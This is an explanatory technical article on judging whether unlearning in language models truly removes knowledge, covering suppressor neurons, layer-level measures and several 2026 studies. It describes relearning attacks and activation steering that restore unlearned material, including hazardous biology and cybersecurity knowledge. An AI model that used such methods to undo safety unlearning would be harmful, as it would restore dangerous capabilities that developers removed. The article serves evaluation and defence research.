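The knowledge neuron's score never changes, which correctly suggests that the model still has the information while it answers wrongly. The suppressor's score is misleading. After unlearning, it is higher than the knowledge neuron's, so a researcher might conclude that the bird concept had spread to a new neuron. During retraining, it falls from 2.8 to 0.4, as if the concept were disappearing, while the right answers come back.

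Attribution would distinguish the two neurons, since the knowledge neuron contributes +6.0 to the answer's score after unlearning and the suppressor contributes −5.8. Switching them off one at a time would also distinguish them, since the answer's score rises to 6.0 without the suppressor and falls to −5.8 without the knowledge neuron. Suppressors like this might also be one reason the share of "forget neurons" rose after unlearning in *CLUE*.

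The score at the last token can also fall while the knowledge neurons at "robin" respond as before, if unlearning changes attention so that information about the robin no longer reaches the end of the sentence. A researcher who uses absent-concept queries can check for this by scoring both positions. Negated queries can't be used for this check, because their contrast at "robin" is zero in any left-to-right model.

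A high score after unlearning doesn't prove that the model has kept the facts it was meant to forget. Unlearning usually targets particular facts, such as which country a celebrity comes from, and the model may still recognise the celebrity's name. Comparing prompts with and without the name would find neurons that respond to the name, and these may have nothing to do with the country. To score the fact, the researcher would need to compare statements that name the right country with ones that name a wrong country, and vary the people and countries so that no single word accounts for the difference.

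### Unlearning without new suppression

Yang and colleagues also designed an unlearning method, SSIUU, that discourages new suppression. It adds a penalty to gradient difference:

total loss = unlearning loss + λ × Σ (attribution now − attribution at the previous step)².

The sum includes only components with negative attributions, so it penalizes the model for strengthening opposition to the answer but not for reducing support for it. The number λ sets the size of the penalty. To save computation, the method uses the attributions of individual weights, although the analysis that motivated it used neurons.

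The researchers then retrained the unlearned models on either 10% of the forgotten questions, testing them on the rest, or 1,000 ordinary instruction-following examples. The table gives the accuracy afterwards for four of the seven methods. Negative preference optimisation (NPO) trains the model to give the forgotten answers a lower probability.

| Method | Llama, some forgotten questions | Llama, ordinary examples | Qwen, some forgotten questions | Qwen, ordinary examples |
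|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 68.4% | 16.7% | 52.6% | 63.6% |
| Gradient difference | 48.1% | 33.3% | 27.8% | 23.3% |
| NPO | 18.3% | 18.6% | 23.3% | 18.2% |
| SSIUU | 14.8% | 13.3% | 4.8% | 13.0% |

Most of these figures are not clear evidence of recovery. Each question had three options, and the researchers stopped unlearning once accuracy had fallen to about 33%, the level of guessing. They then kept only the questions that the model had answered wrongly, so every model started at 0%. A model that had lost the information completely and guessed again would get about 33% of these right. Gradient ascent is well above that in three of the four tests, while SSIUU and NPO never exceed it.

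The samples are also small. The forget set has about 33 questions, and fewer remain after the exclusions, so one question can move a result by several points. The researchers repeated each test three times, but they reported the highest accuracy reached during retraining, which biases the results toward showing recovery.

The results on TOFU, a dataset about invented authors, are easier to interpret. The score is the share of the correct answer's wording that the model reproduces, and the original model scored 90.4%. After retraining on 10% of the forgotten questions, the score rose from 19.3% to 45.4% with gradient difference and from 17.8% to 31.8% with SSIUU. SSIUU therefore resisted retraining better, but some of the forgotten material still seems to have come back. After retraining on ordinary examples instead, the two methods scored almost the same, at 21.0% and 21.1%.

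### How far whole layers change

Neuron scores can miss a change spread thinly over a layer. In *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, Xu, Yue and colleagues (2026) compare whole layers before unlearning, after unlearning, and after retraining. Two of their measures use principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which a set of vectors varies most.

- PCA similarity is the cosine between a layer's main direction in the original model and in the changed one.
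- Mean PCA distance tracks a layer's average position along the original model's two main directions. It measures how far this position moves, averaged over the layers.
- Centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares the overall structure of two sets of vectors. It is close to 1 when the structure is nearly the same and close to 0 when the sets have little in common.
- Fisher information estimates how sensitive the model's loss is to each weight.

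The researchers call forgetting reversible if retraining brings accuracy on the forgotten material almost back to its original level, and catastrophic if the model also loses material it should have kept. Ideally, forgetting is neither reversible nor catastrophic.

The clearest figures come from Yi-6B, a model with 6 billion parameters, after 100 successive requests to remove material with gradient ascent. Before these requests, the model's accuracy on this material was 78.9%. The researchers varied how much each training step changed the weights.

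| Step size in unlearning | Accuracy after unlearning | Accuracy after retraining | PCA distance after unlearning | PCA distance after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest | 16.8% | 80.8% | 9.6 | 2.1 |
| 1.7 times the smallest | 9.1% | 80.0% | 11.5 | 1.4 |
| 10 times the smallest | About 0% | 2.1% | 133.2 | 104.6 |

Accuracy just after unlearning can't predict which models will recover. Another method, training the model on random labels, reduced accuracy to 0.1% at the middle step size and 0.0% at the largest. Retraining raised the first model to 80.8% but the second to only 4.3%. In the gradient-ascent runs, the PCA distance before retraining did distinguish the models that later recovered from those that didn't.

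Neither outcome shows whether the model had erased the material, because the researchers retrained these models on that same material. A model could have reached 80% by learning it again, and several ended above the original 78.9%. The model that failed to recover wasn't a success for unlearning either, because it was too badly damaged to relearn what it was shown. Its accuracy on the material it should have kept had also fallen from 65.5% to zero, and was only 1.8% after retraining.

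Xu and colleagues came closest to the ideal with a method that changes only the most influential weights. Unlearning lowered accuracy on the forgotten material from 78.9% to 37.8%, and retraining raised it to 46.9%. Accuracy on the retained material fell from 65.5% to 55.9%, then rose to 58.3%. They call this forgetting "seemingly irreversible", and they are right to be cautious, because in this run they retrained the model only on retained material. In a second run, they retrained it on unrelated material, and accuracy on the forgotten material rose only from 27.8% to 31.5%.

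The PCA distance in the first of these runs was 11.8, almost the same as the 11.5 in the gradient-ascent run that recovered completely. Similar distances can accompany full recovery or very little, depending on the unlearning method and the retraining data. Xu and colleagues limit their claim about prediction to a fixed retraining procedure, and they conclude that no single measure is enough to certify lasting removal.

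Where unlearning changes the model also matters. Xiang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (*Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs*, 2026) translated TOFU into four languages besides English. They taught models the facts in one language, then had them unlearn the facts in the same language or another. Unlearning in English cut a Qwen model's score on English questions from 93 to about 3. They also compared the models' internal states and found that the early and middle layers largely kept their alignment between languages, while the later layers changed.

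They also partly reversed the change without retraining. Shifting the model's internal state along a single direction while it ran recovered about 50% of the unlearned knowledge in Qwen and 90% in Gemma. This is stronger evidence of hidden knowledge than the alignment between languages, which could survive even if a particular fact were gone.

If unlearning mostly changes the later layers, it could also make a concept seem to have moved when it hasn't. Suppose a concept's neurons score equally high in the middle and late layers of the original model. Unlearning lowers the late scores and leaves the others unchanged, so the middle layers now hold most of the top-ranked neurons. A researcher who looked only at the ranking would conclude that the concept had moved to earlier layers, although no neuron there had changed. Reporting the scores for each layer would prevent this mistake.

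### Internal change and later recovery

The PCA distance suggests that models with larger internal changes recover less. Ataee and Triantafillou (2026), in *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, found the opposite association with a different measure. Their measure, Concept Fisher or CoFi, records how sensitive the model's loss on a given set of texts is to each weight in the attention and MLP parts:

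*F*ᵢ = average over the texts of (gradient of the loss with respect to weight *i*)².

The values for all the weights form one long vector, *F*. The CoFi shift is the relative change in this vector after unlearning:

CoFi shift = |*F* before − *F* after| / |*F* before| × 100%.

For a model with only two weights, a change from (3, 4) to (3, 2) would be a shift of 2/5, or 40%. The researchers calculate the shift on three sets of texts: material to forget, related material to keep, and general text.

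The researchers applied 12 unlearning methods to Llama 3.1 8B to remove hazardous knowledge about biology and cybersecurity, then gave 11 of the resulting models the same brief retraining on a small part of the forgotten material. Models with a larger CoFi shift on the forgotten material tended to regain more accuracy, with a Spearman coefficient of 0.65 (*p* = 0.030). The coefficient would be 1 if ranking the models by shift and by accuracy regained gave the same order.

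The table below makes the reason clearer by comparing the accuracy each model regained with the accuracy it had lost. The losses are calculated from the published scores, and both columns are averages across the biology and cybersecurity questions. RMU pushes the model's internal vectors for the forgotten material towards a random target, direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the model to prefer one response over another, and LoKU+FILA is another method that Ataee and Triantafillou tested.

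| Method | CoFi shift on forgotten material | Accuracy lost in unlearning | Accuracy regained in retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three methods with almost no effect | 0.08% or less | Less than 1 point | Less than 1 point |
| NPO | 6.06% | 16.8 points | 15.9 points |
| Adaptive RMU | 6.43% | 30.8 points | 30.2 points |
| SimNPO, a variant of NPO | 6.56% | 18.3 points | 17.3 points |
| RMU | 7.05% | 27.6 points | 27.4 points |
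| DPO | 7.60% | 5.3 points | 5.9 points |
| Gradient difference | 2.81% | 31.4 points | 0.2 points |
| Gradient ascent | 4.17% | 31.4 points | 0.0 points |
| LoKU+FILA | 14.21% | 33.6 points | 1.2 points |

Three of the models had barely changed, so they had almost nothing to recover. The next five regained at least 95% of what they had lost, regardless of their CoFi shift. DPO had the largest shift of these five and regained the fewest points, because it had lost the fewest. The overall correlation therefore comes largely from the difference between models that unlearned something and models that didn't, and it does little to help predict which of the methods that seem effective will last.

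The last three models had collapsed, although they look resistant to retraining. Their accuracy on general questions fell from 65.7% to between 24% and 27%, about the level of guessing, and stayed below 29% after retraining. Ataee and Triantafillou detect this from the CoFi shift on general text, which was over 11% in all three. A collapsed model can still have the knowledge. Gradient ascent also collapsed Zephyr-7B, another model they tested, but retraining brought back 16.5 of the 30 points lost.

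A contrast score needs the same check. In a collapsed model, the bird neurons may score near zero because no neurons respond normally. Scoring an unrelated concept, such as tools, would expose this. A researcher could also score a related concept, such as mammals, to judge whether a change is specific to birds, because unlearning can affect related knowledge more than its target. With DPO, the CoFi shift was 17.8% on the related material and 7.6% on the material to forget, although accuracy fell slightly less on the related questions.

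### Large differences and small ones

Contrast scores favour large mean differences, which may be the least informative about lasting removal. Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, used PCA to divide a model's MLP activations on the forget set into dominant components, the few directions that account for most of the variation, and minor components, which account for the rest. For each direction they measured how much of the change from unlearning was undone by retraining:

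recovery = (unlearned − retrained) / (unlearned − original).

If the position along one direction is 10 in the original model, 4 after unlearning and 9.5 after retraining, recovery is (4 − 9.5)/(4 − 10) = 0.92. Unlearning mainly changed the dominant components, which often recovered by more than 90%. The minor components recovered less.

Xiao and colleagues explain this with a simplified model of training, in which

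recovery ≈ 1 − exp(−*c* σ² *T*).

Here σ² is the variation along the direction, *T* is the number of retraining steps and *c* is a constant. If a dominant direction has recovered by 90%, a direction with a hundredth of its variation has recovered by only about 2%. The formula assumes that the retraining data vary along the same main directions as the forgotten material, so it may not hold for unrelated data.

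A large contrast tends to belong to the dominant components because it adds variance. With equal numbers of affirmative and negative prompts, a difference of *d* between the means adds *d*²/4 to the variance. For neuron A in the first worked example, which has a contrast of 2.6, that is 1.69. Contrast scores don't correspond exactly to the dominant components, because Xiao and colleagues calculated their components from the forget set alone, and one neuron can contribute to many components. But they also treat the average vector for the forget set as a dominant direction, and the affirmative half of a contrast score is a similar average.

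The score can barely change when unlearning permanently removes part of a concept, yet change a lot when the removal is mostly temporary. Suppose the contrast between bird prompts and other prompts is a vector with a length of 3.0 along a dominant direction and 0.3 along a minor one. Its total length is √(3.0² + 0.3²) = 3.01. If unlearning permanently removes the minor part, the length falls only to 3.00. If unlearning instead removes 2.7 from the dominant part and retraining restores 90% of that, the length falls to 0.42 and then rises to about 2.75.

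It isn't certain that minor components hold the knowledge that matters. Xiao and colleagues tested this indirectly by targeting those components for unlearning. They made a model unlearn a set of cybersecurity questions, retrained it on 80% of the set, and tested it on the other 20%. The original accuracy was 57.6%, and guessing would give about 25%.

| Method | After unlearning | After retraining |
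|---|---|---|
| RMU | 28.7% | 54.6% |
| RMU aimed at minor components | 28.8% | 53.9% |
| MLP Breaking with filtered updates | 20.2% | 37.2% |
| MLP Breaking with filtered updates, aimed at minor components | 25.9% | 31.6% |

MLP Breaking trains the MLPs to give outputs unrelated to their original ones, and the filter removes dominant directions from each weight update. Aiming RMU at minor components made almost no difference by itself, but combined with the filter, it lowered accuracy after retraining by 5.6 points. The filter made a larger difference, since MLP Breaking without either technique ended at 55.8%. Because the filter also avoids dominant directions, these results support the general idea of avoiding them more than they support the new method alone.

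### Comparing neuron scores, layer measures and held-out tests

The last experiment is a held-out retraining test that uses Deeb and Roger's design, described earlier. The table compares what this test and the other kinds of evidence can establish.

| Evidence | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Contrast score of a neuron | The neuron responds differently to the two sets of prompts | Whether it supports or suppresses the answer, and whether it carries the fact or responds to words |
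| Attribution of a neuron | Whether the neuron supports or opposes the answer at present | Whether the model could answer without the neuron |
| Measures of whole layers or all weights | How much the model changed, and for some measures in which layers | Whether the change removed knowledge, hid it or damaged the model |
| Retraining on the forgotten material itself | Whether the model can still learn the material | Whether any of it had remained |
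| Retraining with held-out facts | That information remained, if the held-out facts return | Where it was, and whether it is gone if the facts don't return |

A held-out test still needs a baseline. Retraining can teach a model the format of the questions, and a model that scores below the level of guessing can improve by starting to guess. MLP Breaking with filtered updates began at 20.2%, so nearly 5 points of its rise could have come from guessing. When the forgotten facts are about invented authors, a researcher can build a control by training a second model that never learned those facts and giving it the same retraining. If the control reaches 30% on the held-out questions and the unlearned model reaches 55%, the extra 25 points are evidence that unlearning left information behind. The held-out set should also include wordings unlike those in the retraining data.

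Neuron scores become more useful once such a test has shown that information remained. Neurons that had high scores and positive attributions immediately after unlearning, while the model was still answering wrongly, may have carried the hidden knowledge. Others that gained high scores only during retraining may have learned something new. The researcher can switch off each group separately in the retrained model and test the model on the held-out facts. If accuracy falls only when the first group is off, the concept probably stayed where it was. If it falls only when the second group is off, the knowledge must have survived in some other form that the scores did not detect, because retraining never supplied those facts.

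If the held-out facts don't return, the test shows only that the amount of retraining used was not enough to recover them. Ataee and Triantafillou retrained every model by the same fixed amount and expect that more retraining would have recovered more. The model's general accuracy must also be intact for the result to count in favour of the unlearning.
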